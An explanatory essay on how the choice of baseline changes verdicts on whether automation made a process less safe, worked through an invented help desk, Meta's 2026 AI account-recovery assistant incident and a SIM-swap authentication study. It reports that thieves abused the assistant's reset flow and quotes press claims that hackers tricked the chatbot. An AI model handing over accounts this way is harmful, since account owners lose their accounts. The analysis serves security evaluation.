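# Choosing a baseline when judging whether automation made a process less safe

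## What a baseline is and how it changes the verdict

When an organisation automates a process, software takes over decisions that people, or an older and simpler program, used to make. Banks use software to block suspicious card payments, hospitals use it to read scans, and web companies use chatbots to help customers recover lost accounts. When something goes wrong, critics often say that automation made the process less safe, but they may not say less safe than what. A *baseline* is the process or standard with which someone compares the automated process.

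Two people can agree on every fact about a failure and still reach different verdicts because they use different baselines. For example, they may judge the Instagram account thefts of 2026 differently if one compares Meta's AI recovery assistant with the support it replaced and the other compares it with the safest recovery process Meta could have built.

Often nobody has measured a baseline. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps) and looked at 86 systems in real or pilot use. Only 39% of those who answered the question had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Interviews with 20 teams revealed two reasons: some agents do a job that nobody did before, and others replace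 a mix of staff, old software and documents that is hard to test as a whole. The percentages are rough because the survey reached people mostly through conferences, courses and professional networks.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, observe that organisations rarely count the errors of an existing process, and tend to accept it as safe because it has not yet caused a major failure or because nothing better is available. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and aims only to show that a new system is "no less safe than an accepted comparator". However, people may have accepted that comparator without ever checking how safe it is.

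### Five things to compare with

The *historical baseline* is what the old process did before the automation. It suits anyone who wants to know whether things got worse. It is also usually the easiest baseline to use, since last year's records may already exist. Its weakness is that fraud levels and customers also change over time, and a comparison with the old process mixes the effects of those changes with the effects of the automation.

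To find out whether the automation caused the change, an evaluator needs the *counterfactual baseline*, which is what would have happened in the same period without the automation. The evaluator can't observe this, because the organisation did automate, and has to estimate it, perhaps from a similar organisation that kept the old process.

The *best practicable alternative* is the safest process the operator could reasonably have used instead, and it is the baseline for judging whether the operator was careless. An operator can improve on a terrible old process and still be careless if a much safer one was available at a similar price. A related principle in safety engineering requires the operator to reduce safety risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this principle among the standard ways to decide how much risk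 to accept. Most of the disagreement will be about what was reasonable, since critics know after the event which alternative would have worked and rarely have to pay for it.

*No service* means that nobody does the job, and it is the baseline for deciding whether the service was worth having. If a company offers no way to recover an account, no thief can abuse the recovery process, so a comparison that counts only thefts will always favor having no service. That option looks worse once the comparison also counts the customers who never get back into their accounts.

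A *fixed standard* is a required level of safety that does not depend on how safe the previous process was. It determines whether a process is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A reactor that is half as dangerous as its predecessor still fails the standard if its risk is above the limit.

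Real rules sometimes combine these. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that it forbids a new system from being more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the old process is the baseline only if it was the best of its kind.

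A moving baseline can also allow safety standards to fall. Williams and colleagues found that at least six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that refer to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. A company might therefore relax its own precautions when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. They remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each new model can look only slightly riskier than what is already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Risk can build up in the same way at any company that compares each software update only with the previous version. Ten updates that each increase the risk by 5% increase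 it by 63% in total.

### Marginal risk and total harm

The gap between a process and its baseline is the *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = R(new) − R(baseline)

R is the risk of a process, so a positive result means the new process added risk. Chen and colleagues use this formula in a method for comparing processes when nobody knows the right answers. They treat R as a list of separate risks, including safety, privacy, fairness and cost. A new process can be better on one risk and worse on another, so the subtraction gives no single verdict until someone decides how much each risk counts.

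Marginal risk is attractive because it is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate, but two systems can still be ranked. However, each baseline gives its own marginal risk, and the same system can be riskier than one baseline and safer than another.

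R itself needs some care. Safety-critical industries usually express risk as severity times likelihood. To get the harm that a process does over a month or a year, one must also multiply by how often it runs:

total harm = number of cases × harm rate × severity

Automation typically changes the number of cases, the error rate and the severity of errors. Software is cheap to run, so an organisation that automates handles more cases. The error rate also changes, ideally falling. Severity may change too, for instance if the software has authority to do things that a junior employee could not. A report that gives only the harm rate leaves out the number of cases and the severity. Williams and colleagues argue that the total harm from chatbots that give bad health advice probably grows with the number of users, even if no single conversation becomes more dangerous.

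The rate is also ambiguous because it depends on the denominator. *Harm per case* divides the harm by everything the process handled, including the many honest and routine requests. *Harm per attack* divides it by hostile attempts only. If an operator's defences improve while attacks on it increase, it can truthfully report less harm per attack in the same month that more people are harmed.

### An invented help desk

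The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a help desk, staffed by people, for customers who have lost access to their accounts. The desk receives 200 fraudulent requests a month from thieves posing as customers, and 50% succeed, so thieves take 100 accounts. The company then replaces the desk with an AI assistant. The assistant receives 2,000 fraudulent requests a month, and 10% succeed, so thieves take 200 accounts.

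Account theft was growing anyway. If the company had kept the old desk, fraudulent requests would have risen to 600 a month, and thieves would have taken 300 accounts at the old success rate. The company could also have used a simple scripted check, such as a code sent to a phone number that the customer registered long ago. The script would have let through 1% of those 600 requests, or 6.

| Process | Fraudulent requests a month | Share that succeed | Accounts stolen a month | Marginal risk of the AI (accounts a month) |
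|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | |
| Old desk, before the change | 200 | 50% | 100 | +100 |
| Old desk, had it stayed | 600 | 50% | 300 | −100 |
| Scripted check | 600 | 1% | 6 | +194 |
| No recovery service | 0 | | 0 | +200 |

The AI is five times safer per attack and a third better than what would have happened without it, but it is twice as bad as the past and more than thirty times worse than the script. All four comparisons are true, so a company spokesman could cite either of the first two, a journalist could cite the historical one, and a lawyer for the victims would cite the comparison with the script.

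A fixed standard still requires someone to choose its units, and that choice can change the verdict. If a regulator allows at most 50 thefts a month, the AI fails, and so do both versions of the old desk. If the regulator instead allows at most 20% of fraudulent requests to succeed, the AI passes comfortably.

Three changes account for the rise from 100 thefts to 200. The general rise in fraud would have added 200 thefts under the old desk. Thieves succeed less often against the AI, which prevents 240 thefts among the 600 requests that would have come anyway. The AI also attracts another 1,400 requests, perhaps because it answers instantly at any hour and a thief can try repeatedly, and these add 140 thefts. The company didn't choose the general rise in fraud, but its automation caused those last 140 thefts, which a comparison of success rates leaves out.

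The verdict that the AI is less safe than the script is very robust. Even if the script had drawn the same 2,000 fraudulent requests as the AI, thieves would have taken only 20 accounts. It would need 20,000 a month to do as badly as the AI. The verdict that the AI is safer than the old desk is much less robust, because it assumes that fraudulent requests to the desk would have risen to 600, a figure nobody observed. If they had risen only to 400, the old desk would have lost 200 accounts, the same as the AI. Below 400, the AI is worse. Anyone who defends the AI with the counterfactual baseline therefore needs good evidence for the figure of 600.

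Suppose that 10,000 honest customers also ask for help each month in every version. The old desk wrongly turned away 8% of them (800 people), and the AI turns away 3% (300). The script, which can't help anyone who has changed their phone number, turns away 20% (2,000). With no service, all 10,000 stay locked out.

These customers change the harm per case. Before the automation, thieves took 100 accounts in 10,200 requests of all kinds, or about 10 per thousand. With the AI, they take 200 in 12,000, or about 17 per thousand. Harm per case rose by about two thirds even though harm per attack fell by four fifths.

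They also make the script look worse. Whether it beats the AI now depends on how bad a theft is compared with a wrongful lockout. Compared with the AI, the script prevents 194 thefts but causes 1,700 more lockouts, so it is the better choice if one theft is worse than about nine lockouts. That seems likely for a customer who loses a business account, or years of private messages to a blackmailer, but it may not be true for a rarely used forum account. The AI is better than the old desk as it would have been, however thefts and lockouts are weighted, because it has fewer of both. It is also better than no service unless a theft is worse than about 48 lockouts.

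### Why the two sets of figures may not be comparable

The comparisons so far assumed that both processes handle similar requests. In practice the results may differ because the two processes handled different cases, which is called a *selection effect*. The "five times safer" figure is vulnerable to this. Suppose that 1,700 of the 2,000 fraudulent requests to the AI were crude copies that any human clerk would have rejected. The 200 thefts then came from 300 serious attempts, a success rate of 67%, which is worse than the old desk's 50%. A selection effect also occurs when an organisation gives the software its routine cases and leaves the difficult ones to staff, whose error rate then rises even though none of them got worse at the job.

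*Selective labels* are outcomes that people see only for some cases, because the decision itself hides the rest. Bail is the standard example, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses it: if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back for trial. Medicine has long known a close relative under the name of verification bias, which, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients go on to the definitive examination. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while working on small loans. Where the AI would have refused a loan that an officer granted, the repayment record showed who was right. Where the AI would have granted a loan that the officer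 refused, there was no loan and no record. Past records can therefore test a stricter system but not a more lenient one. In the simplest case D'Amour gives the size of the resulting uncertainty:

width of the uncertainty = (1 + ℓ) × P(the person refused and the AI would have accepted)

Here P is the share of all cases that fit the description, and ℓ is the loss from a wrong refusal when the loss from a wrong acceptance is 1. More records of the same kind do not shrink it. The help desk has the same problem. Turning away a thief and turning away an owner can leave the same line in the log, so the desk could not have worked out its 50% success rate from its logs.

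*Displacement* happens when attackers move to another target or method after a defence changes. If the company had installed the script, some thieves might have gone back to tricking people out of their passwords, and the fall from 300 thefts to 6 would overstate the gain. Displacement can also count in the AI's favour, because if some of its 1,400 extra requests came from thieves who gave up on other methods, part of its harm replaced harm elsewhere. The evidence on ordinary crime is against the common assumption that displacement cancels out any improvement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting. They found that displacement was the exception and that, where it did occur, it was smaller on average than the gain. However, *Hot spots policing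 of small geographic areas effects on crime* warns that displacement is very hard to detect, because the displaced crimes may fall outside the areas and types of crime that researchers watch. The findings also may not apply to fraudulent requests, because someone who sends them by the thousand may only have to change a web address, while a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood.

The best remedy for most of these problems is a *concurrent control*, a group handled by the old process while the new process handles another. If cases are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike and face the same outside conditions, so the old process's results stand in for the counterfactual baseline. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, adapt this design to decisions that people still make, choosing at random the cases in which the person sees an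 AI recommendation. As D'Amour explains, the difference in results between people with the AI and people without it can then be measured exactly, despite selective labels. For the AI deciding alone, the same data give only an upper and a lower limit.

Concurrent controls are less reliable when attackers are involved, because they assume that what happens in one case does not affect another. If the company had sent half its customers to the old desk and half to the AI, thieves would soon have noticed which was easier to fool and targeted it. The easier target would then have looked less safe than if it had been the only option, and the harder one safer.

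Most organisations keep no control, so after they switch over they see only the results of the process they run. For teams of people and AI, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes giving a sample of the same tasks to people alone and to the AI alone, and spending a limited budget on the tasks where the missing result is hardest to predict. That works for reading a chest X-ray, which looks the same the second time, but it is harder to repeat a phone call with a thief who was improvising.

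### Harm to one person, and who picks the default

Totals say little to a customer who has lost an account and wants to know whether the automation harmed *her*. The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. In 2022 Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into mathematics. They compare what happened with what would have happened under some *default action*:

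harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U measures how well off the person is. The expectation runs over what might have happened under the default, given everything known about what did happen. The "max" means that only losses count. Gains go into a separate sum, the benefit, and the two are linked:

average gain over the default = expected benefit − expected harm

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so comparing survival rates shows no difference between them. But compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Treatment 2 offsets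 these deaths by saving 40% of all patients from dying of the disease, compared with 30% for treatment 1. They observe that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

The help desk has the same structure. The AI reduces thefts by 100 compared with keeping the old desk. But suppose the 1,400 extra fraudulent requests it received were aimed at people no thief would otherwise have targeted. About 140 of those people lost accounts they would have kept under the old desk. The AI therefore harmed at least 140 people and spared at least 240. A company that announces "100 fewer thefts" is correct, but that figure doesn't show the harm to the 140.

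The obvious objection is that whoever chooses the default action seems to determine the verdict. If the default is the script, nearly all of the 200 victims have a claim. If it is the old desk, a victim whose account a clerk would also have given away has none. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) acknowledges in an appendix that its theory offers no general method for choosing a default and leaves the choice to the person who applies it. The defence is that a question about harm is incomplete without a default, just as nobody can say whether a drug is effective without saying compared with what. The context usually supplies the default. If a doctor neglects a patient, the default is the treatment in the clinical guidelines. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the default is doing nothing, so the passer-by failed to help but did no harm.

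In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose a rival definition that compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, and they face the same problem of choosing a baseline. They imagine a hospital whose AI reads brain scans more accurately than people do, but misses an operable tumour that a person would probably have seen. The patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a human reader would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the AI was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that it shows the two sides are disagreeing about the default.

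That is partly right. The dispute should be about which default to use, but agreeing on that doesn't settle it. The comparison with drug trials is also somewhat misleading, because researchers in a trial fix the control treatment before they have any results. After an accident, the family and the hospital each choose a default when they already know which one favours them. Clinical guidelines can limit that choice in medicine, but there is no comparable standard for what a web company's account recovery should have been.

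Even when both sides agree that a person would otherwise have decided, they have to imagine how well that person would have done. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, argue that experts will probably imagine someone too good. Research on overconfidence suggests that experts overrate their own accuracy, and once they know where a tumour was, they feel sure that they would have seen it. Lehner and Yeo illustrate the consequences with made-up figures for a radiology department. With the AI, clinicians find 80% of cancers instead of 72.5%. In 2.5% of all cases the AI leads the clinician to find a cancer that she would have missed, and in 1% it leads her to miss one that she would have found. But hospitals investigate missed cancers and hardly ever investigate correct diagnoses, so Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of the AI's extra misses come to light, but only 1%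 of its extra finds. On their scale, the diagnoses themselves are worth 0.40 with the AI and 0.18 without it. Subtracting the expected blame lowers the score with the AI to 0.15, so the hospital would do better not to use it.

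## Meta's account recovery assistant and the support it replaced

Meta moved part of its customer support to an AI assistant between December 2025 and March 2026. Meta said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, a post of 4 December 2025, that it was testing the assistant on Facebook and might bring it to its other apps. Meta (2026) announced a wider rollout on Facebook and Instagram on 19 March. The assistant could reset passwords and typically replied in under five seconds. It had also started to help people who could not log in, though at first only in "select cases" in the United States and Canada.

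The recovery system could send a password reset link to an email address that had nothing to do with the account. Thieves began using this flaw to take over Instagram accounts around 17 April, according to a notice Meta filed in Maine, described in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026). Word of the method spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of a senior member of the US Space Force that weekend. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day, though some people reported thefts for a few more days.

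Meta notified 20,225 people. That is probably the maximum number who lost control of their accounts, although Whittaker wrote that "at least" that many had. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, called the figure of 37 users in that state an upper bound because some of them may have been real owners resetting their own passwords. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, the true total is somewhat below 20,225.

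Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, probably protected the accounts that used it. Meta told Nebraska that it did, and the hackers who published the method told their followers the same, though the two had no reason to agree on a story. Meta's count therefore leaves out anyone whose password a thief reset but whose second factor kept the thief out.

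### Whether the AI was at fault

Meta told Nebraska that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Most press reports instead described hackers tricking a chatbot. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, said AI bots are like human support staff in being eager to help and open to persuasion.

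If hackers had talked the language model out of following a rule, their success should have depended on the wording, and some attempts should have failed. If the check was missing, an ordinary request should have worked every time. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reported that hackers got in simply by asking, which fits the missing check better. Meta's logs would show how often the system refused.

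Meta could have stopped the thefts by repairing the check and keeping the chatbot, but not by replacing the chatbot with a plain web form and leaving the check broken. So on Meta's account this was mainly an ordinary software failure, of a kind that could have happened at a company in 2005.

But that doesn't excuse Meta's decision to connect the assistant to the password reset system. The assistant could start resets for people who had not logged in, and the system carried them out without confirming who was asking. The safest place for that check is the last step before the account changes, where it applies to every request, whether from a chatbot, a form or an employee. Meta evidently knew the check mattered, because it promised to fix it before relaunching the tool. Testing resets with a few unfamiliar email addresses before the launch would very likely have exposed the bug.

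Meta's defence is therefore accurate only if "the tool" means the conversational part alone. A customer who lost an account dealt with the whole system, so the comparison with a baseline has to cover the whole system. Whether the faulty part was a language model or a few lines of conventional code matters for the repair, but not for judging whether automation made account recovery less safe.

### Support before the assistant

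Some coverage compared the assistant with a much more careful process. Park (2026) wrote in *Hackers Tricked Meta AI Into Handing Over Instagram Accounts* that Instagram usually confirms a phone number, an email address or a government ID before it restores an account. A reader could easily conclude that before Meta introduced the AI, a person at the company checked who had sent each request.

No such person existed for most users. PetaPixel's *Instagram and Facebook Users Turn to Small Claims Courts* (2024) quotes the journalist Karissa Bell, who found that Meta had too few human support workers and that its help pages sent hacked users to confusing automated tools. Many of these tools led to dead ends, or to emails that were useless once a thief had changed the account's details. A $14.99 monthly subscription gave access to human support, but going by users' reports, its record in recovering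 hacked accounts was "spotty at best". Krebs on Security quotes another security blog as saying that owners could spend weeks going back and forth with an automated ticketing system.

In its launch announcement, Meta claimed that the assistant offered shorter waits than people had when they searched the help centre or other websites for answers. It did not compare the assistant with human support staff, although in the same announcement it compared its new content moderation systems with human review teams. The assistant mostly replaced older software and people's own searching, so careful human agents are the wrong historical baseline for an ordinary Instagram user.

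Meta did have a human process for a small group. Staff could report a lost account through an internal channel called Oops (Online Operations), and a support team would restore it. Meta intended it for special cases such as public figures and employees' friends and relatives. Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* summarises a 2022 investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, which found that requests to Oops had grown from about 22,000 in 2017 to 50,270 in 2020. Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors for taking over accounts, and some had reportedly accepted thousands of dollars in bribes. According to Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'*, contracted security guards received access to the channel when they started work.

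The scandal shows that human support was vulnerable to bribery in a way that a chatbot is not. But the count of two dozen workers is not enough to calculate an error rate, because one corrupt guard might have given away a single account or hundreds. Engadget and Fox Business also differ on whether the firings took place over one year or several. Some of the bribes may have paid for something other than theft. The *Journal* spoke to businesses that charged users for access to insiders willing to retrieve accounts against company policy, and some of those users were presumably the real owners.

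The number of requests limits how much harm Oops could have done. Even if every Oops request in 2020 had been a theft of one account, there would have been about 137 thefts a day. Thieves using the 2026 flaw took up to 20,225 accounts in about 44 days, or roughly 460 a day. So unless Meta's count is far too high or Oops had grown enormously since 2020, the new system lost accounts much faster than Oops could have.

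That settles the comparison with Oops in terms of total thefts, but Oops served few people. The comparison with the automated forms that everyone else used lacks a figure for how often thieves got through them. Published accounts describe how badly the forms served account owners but hardly mention how well they kept thieves out. A form that almost never restores an account may be very hard to abuse, because it blocks thieves and owners equally.

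### Fifty test calls to phone companies

Would human staff have stopped the thieves if Meta had employed enough of them to handle every request? The best evidence comes from a different industry. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested how US phone companies handled a similar request. In a SIM swap, the company moves a customer's number to a new SIM card, which customers need when the old one breaks. A thief who arranges a swap receives the victim's calls and texts, including the codes that banks and websites send to confirm a login.

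The researchers, from Princeton University, opened 50 prepaid accounts, one for each of ten invented identities at each of five companies. They used every account for at least a week to build up a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service from other phones, said the SIM card seemed faulty and asked to switch to a new one. They pretended to know only the customer's name and phone number, plus whatever an outsider could arrange without breaking into anything. When they could not answer a security question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. After each apparent success, the team made test calls to confirm that the number had moved to the new SIM card.

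The callers took over 39 of the 50 numbers, or 78%.

| Company | Successful swaps out of 10 | How the caller got through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of recent calls or payments |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Details of recent calls |
| Verizon | 10 | Details of recent calls or payments |
| Tracfone | 6 | Staff made the change without a successful check |
| US Mobile | 3 | Staff made the change without a successful check |

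The three large companies accepted as proof of identity facts that an outsider could influence in advance, so their staff could follow the rules and still hand over the number. Staff at the two small companies broke the rules in nine cases by handing over the number after callers failed to answer their questions. Lee and colleagues concluded that the companies' computer systems allowed account changes without a successful check. Seven years later, Meta's system had the same weakness, with software in place of the employee.

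Callers at every company could also fail several questions and still succeed, because they needed only one correct answer. One AT&T employee told a caller whether their guesses at a date were getting closer.

The differences between companies are less informative than they look, partly because each company received only ten calls. A company that failed all ten could have a true failure rate as low as about 70%, and US Mobile's could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test's rules also favored the small companies. Most of their questions concerned personal details that a real thief could find online, but the research assistants were not allowed to use such details. A better-prepared thief might have done as well at these companies as at AT&T.

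For the same reason, 78% is probably too low for determined attackers. It may be too high for the average customer, because it comes only from prepaid accounts, which made up about 21% of US mobile connections. The researchers also tried one ordinary contract account at each of the three large companies and found tentative signs of stronger checks. Fifty scripted calls to five prepaid services can't support a national rate. Lee and colleagues record that Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, nonetheless cited the study as showing that "four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States are successful".

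Even so, test calls are a good way to measure a human process that nobody has documented. The Princeton team owned all the accounts and every caller was posing as a thief, so the team knew that every request was fraudulent. A company's own logs lack that ground truth. The method also costs little and endangers no real customer. It doesn't measure how many thieves try or how often the same staff turn away honest customers. The team could have measured wrongful refusals by having some callers play forgetful owners.

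The study led to changes. In January 2020 T-Mobile told the researchers that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. The FCC began work on new rules in September 2021 and adopted them in November 2023, citing the Princeton research more than 50 times. The rules require companies to tell customers immediately about a requested SIM change (FCC, 2023). According to HWG's *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023), they also cover prepaid customers and require companies to use secure checks, have a procedure for failed attempts, let customers lock their accounts, train staff and keep records. The rules were due to apply from 8 July 2024, five years after the study's calls. Three days before that date, the FCC postponed all of them until another government office had finished reviewing the paperwork they would create, according to a legal bulletin, TLP's *FCC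 Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024).

All this weakens the claim that a human agent would have checked a thief's identity. Four of the five phone companies already had a secure way to identify callers, but their staff still gave away numbers to people who failed that check or were never asked to take it. Agents at Meta might have done better or worse, and the bribery cases give no reason to assume they would have done better. Park described the official procedure, which stops thieves only if staff or software enforce it.

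If human agents at Meta would have been fooled as often as those at the five phone companies, and the 2026 system failed every time, then the share of attacks that succeeded against accounts without two-factor authentication rose from 78% to 100%. That increase is real but not huge, and it can't by itself explain 20,225 victims.

### What an email check would have stopped

Meta's system looks much worse when the baseline is a simple script. A script that sends reset links only to an address already on the account would have blocked every theft of this kind, because each one depended on sending the link to a different address. Compared with that script, the marginal risk of the 2026 system was up to 20,225 stolen accounts in six weeks.

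However, the simplest version of the script fails the people who most need help. Thieves usually change the email address and phone number soon after they take over an account. Sara Isgur, a Facebook user in San Diego, says this happened to her in June 2023. In her lawsuit against Meta, *Class Action Complaint* (Isgur, 2024), she alleges that she tried every recovery step the company offered without success, because the thief had replaced the contact details those steps relied on. After such a change, a check against the *current* address sends the reset link to the thief and keeps the owner out.

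A better script could accept an address that the owner had used for years, even if somebody removed it yesterday, and treat one added yesterday as suspect. Meta probably has the records to do this, since its letter to Nebraska describes the unsafe requests as those with an address "not previously associated with the account". Owners who have lost all their old addresses would need another method. Meta had already built one, a selfie video to confirm identity, and had improved its recognition of the devices and places that people normally log in from. Another option is to delay the change for 24 hours and warn the customer, as Lee and colleagues suggested phone companies do after a failed check. A delay inconveniences an honest owner, but it may stop a thief who needs to finish before the owner notices.

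The best practicable alternative was therefore the same assistant with a working check and a slower route for hard cases, which would not have required hiring thousands of people. Meta itself identified this safer option within a week of finding the bug and proposed to adopt it. Of all the comparisons, this one most firmly supports the conclusion that Meta's system was much less safe than one it could easily have built.

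### Owners who never got back in

A company that offered no account recovery would have avoided these thefts too, but it would have left owners without help. Many owners had almost no service in the years before the assistant. In March 2024 the attorneys general of 40 US states and the District of Columbia wrote to Meta about stolen accounts. Their letter, NAAG's *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), reports that complaints to the New York office rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023, with another 128 in January 2024. Vermont's complaints rose by 740% in a year and Pennsylvania's by 270%. The officials wrote, "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company". The letter also quotes people who had repeatedly filled in forms without getting an answer, including one who had been trying for two years to regain an account that Meta had disabled.

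These complaints are good evidence that some owners waited months or years, but poor evidence of how many did. People complain to an attorney general only if they think of doing so, and publicity about the problem could increase complaints even if thefts did not rise. The percentages for Vermont and Pennsylvania also come without the underlying numbers.

They also don't show that cutting human staff caused the rise. Isgur blames Meta's layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023, and calls the result "predictable and immediate". The attorneys general noted the same timing but said they were not certain of any connection. New York's two published totals are from 2019 and 2023, so they can't show how much of the increase came before the layoffs.

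Having no service also does more harm than the invented help desk example suggested, because a thief is often using the locked-out owner's account. Isgur alleges that the thief who took hers was still trying to cheat her friends and family when she sued, about 15 months after the theft. Poor recovery makes every other kind of account theft worse because it lets the thief keep the account for longer. It also creates demand for corrupt help. PetaPixel describes owners who hired hackers to get their accounts back. The businesses that sold access to Meta insiders were meeting the same demand.

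One rough way to compare the harms is to count the days that thieves held accounts. The 2026 thefts lasted about six weeks at most, because Meta then put every account it knew to be affected behind a security check. If all 20,225 accounts had been stolen on the first day, which certainly overstates the harm, thieves would have held them for a total of about 890,000 account-days. About 2,000 owners in Isgur's position, at roughly 450 days each, would add up to the same total. If the assistant spared a few thousand owners an ordeal like hers, it did more good than harm on this measure.

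Days are an imperfect unit, though, because a thief can copy private messages in an hour, and a business account is worth more to criminals than most personal ones. Meta has not said how many locked-out owners the assistant helped. The number may have been small, since on Instagram the assistant had only begun to offer that help in selected cases. The assistant could therefore have been better or worse than no service.

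### Meta's claim of a 30% improvement

When Meta announced the assistant in December 2025, it gave two figures that seem to be the missing evidence. "New account hacks" had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in the past year, and the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. Both figures appeared under a heading about easier account support, and Meta later added news of the March rollout above them on the same page.

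Meta's figures for the fall in hacks and the rise in recoveries may be accurate, but they don't show whether the assistant was safe. Both cover 2025, when Meta was only testing the assistant, and only on Facebook, and both predate the Instagram thefts by months. Meta credits the fall in hacks to security systems that block suspicious logins, and the rise in recoveries to a set of changes that included better alerts, recognition of familiar devices and selfie videos.

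These figures would be hard to interpret even for 2025. A relative rise of 30% could mean that recoveries went from 10% of attempts to 13%, or from 60% to 78%. Meta does not say what it counts as an attempt. If it counts only owners who reach a certain step in the process, the success rate could rise because more owners with difficult cases drop out before that step. The number of hacks is also hard to interpret, because Meta can count only the hacks it finds out about and may miss cases where the owner can't get an answer from support.

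The claimed fall in hacks still helps in judging the scale of the 2026 thefts. The roughly 20,000 thefts would have cancelled out a 30% fall only if there had been about 67,000 hacks or fewer the year before. Facebook alone has some three billion monthly users, and Isgur alleges that hackers have taken hundreds of thousands of accounts. If the total was that large, the thefts using the flaw added only modestly to the usual number. It is quite possible that accounts became safer overall while recovery became more dangerous.

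Meta also reported that most people who gave feedback on the assistant had a good experience. Users who give feedback are rarely typical, and satisfaction is a poor measure of safety in account recovery, because a thief who received a reset link would presumably be satisfied too.

### How the flaw changed what thieves did

Judging by the 78% success rate at the phone companies, fooling a person looks about as likely to work as exploiting the bug, but it would have taken much more time. To steal 20,225 accounts from human agents at that rate, thieves would have had to make about 26,000 calls, or nearly 600 a day for six weeks. At ten minutes each, the calls would have taken more than 4,000 hours, and agents might have noticed the same voices or the same story. The assistant typically replied within five seconds, at any hour and to any number of people at once.

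Sharing a method also works better against software than against phone agents. A trick that fools one agent may fail with the next, and at US Mobile it failed seven times out of ten. Meta used the same software for all its users, so a method that worked for one thief would work for others until Meta changed something. Once a video of the method was on Telegram, an attacker didn't need skill or a convincing manner. The hackers who posted it also claimed to have taken short account names, which collectors prize, with a total resale value of more than half a million dollars.

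Meta has not published a daily count of the thefts, so the average of 460 a day does not show how many came after the method became public. If thieves took most of the 20,225 accounts in the last few days, publicity caused most of the thefts, and a faster response might have prevented them. If thieves took the accounts steadily from 17 April, a smaller group exploited the flaw for six weeks without Meta noticing.

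Automated recovery is a single point of failure, so a company that watches it closely enough can also repair it for everyone at once. When Meta understood the problem, it switched off the tool, cancelled every outstanding reset link and locked the affected accounts until their owners proved who they were. Nobody can correct a human workforce that quickly. Meta's cases against corrupt staff took at least a year, and the phone companies' weaknesses were still awaiting regulation five years after the Princeton calls.

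The counterfactual baseline is much harder to estimate. Some of the victims would have lost their accounts anyway. Thieves have long wanted short names and famous accounts, and without the flaw they might have tried phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords) or bribed an insider. Such cases seem unlikely to make up most of the 20,225, because phishing and bribery take more effort per account, and thieves with a method that needed almost no effort had reason to take accounts that weren't worth phishing or bribing for. But nobody has shown this with data.

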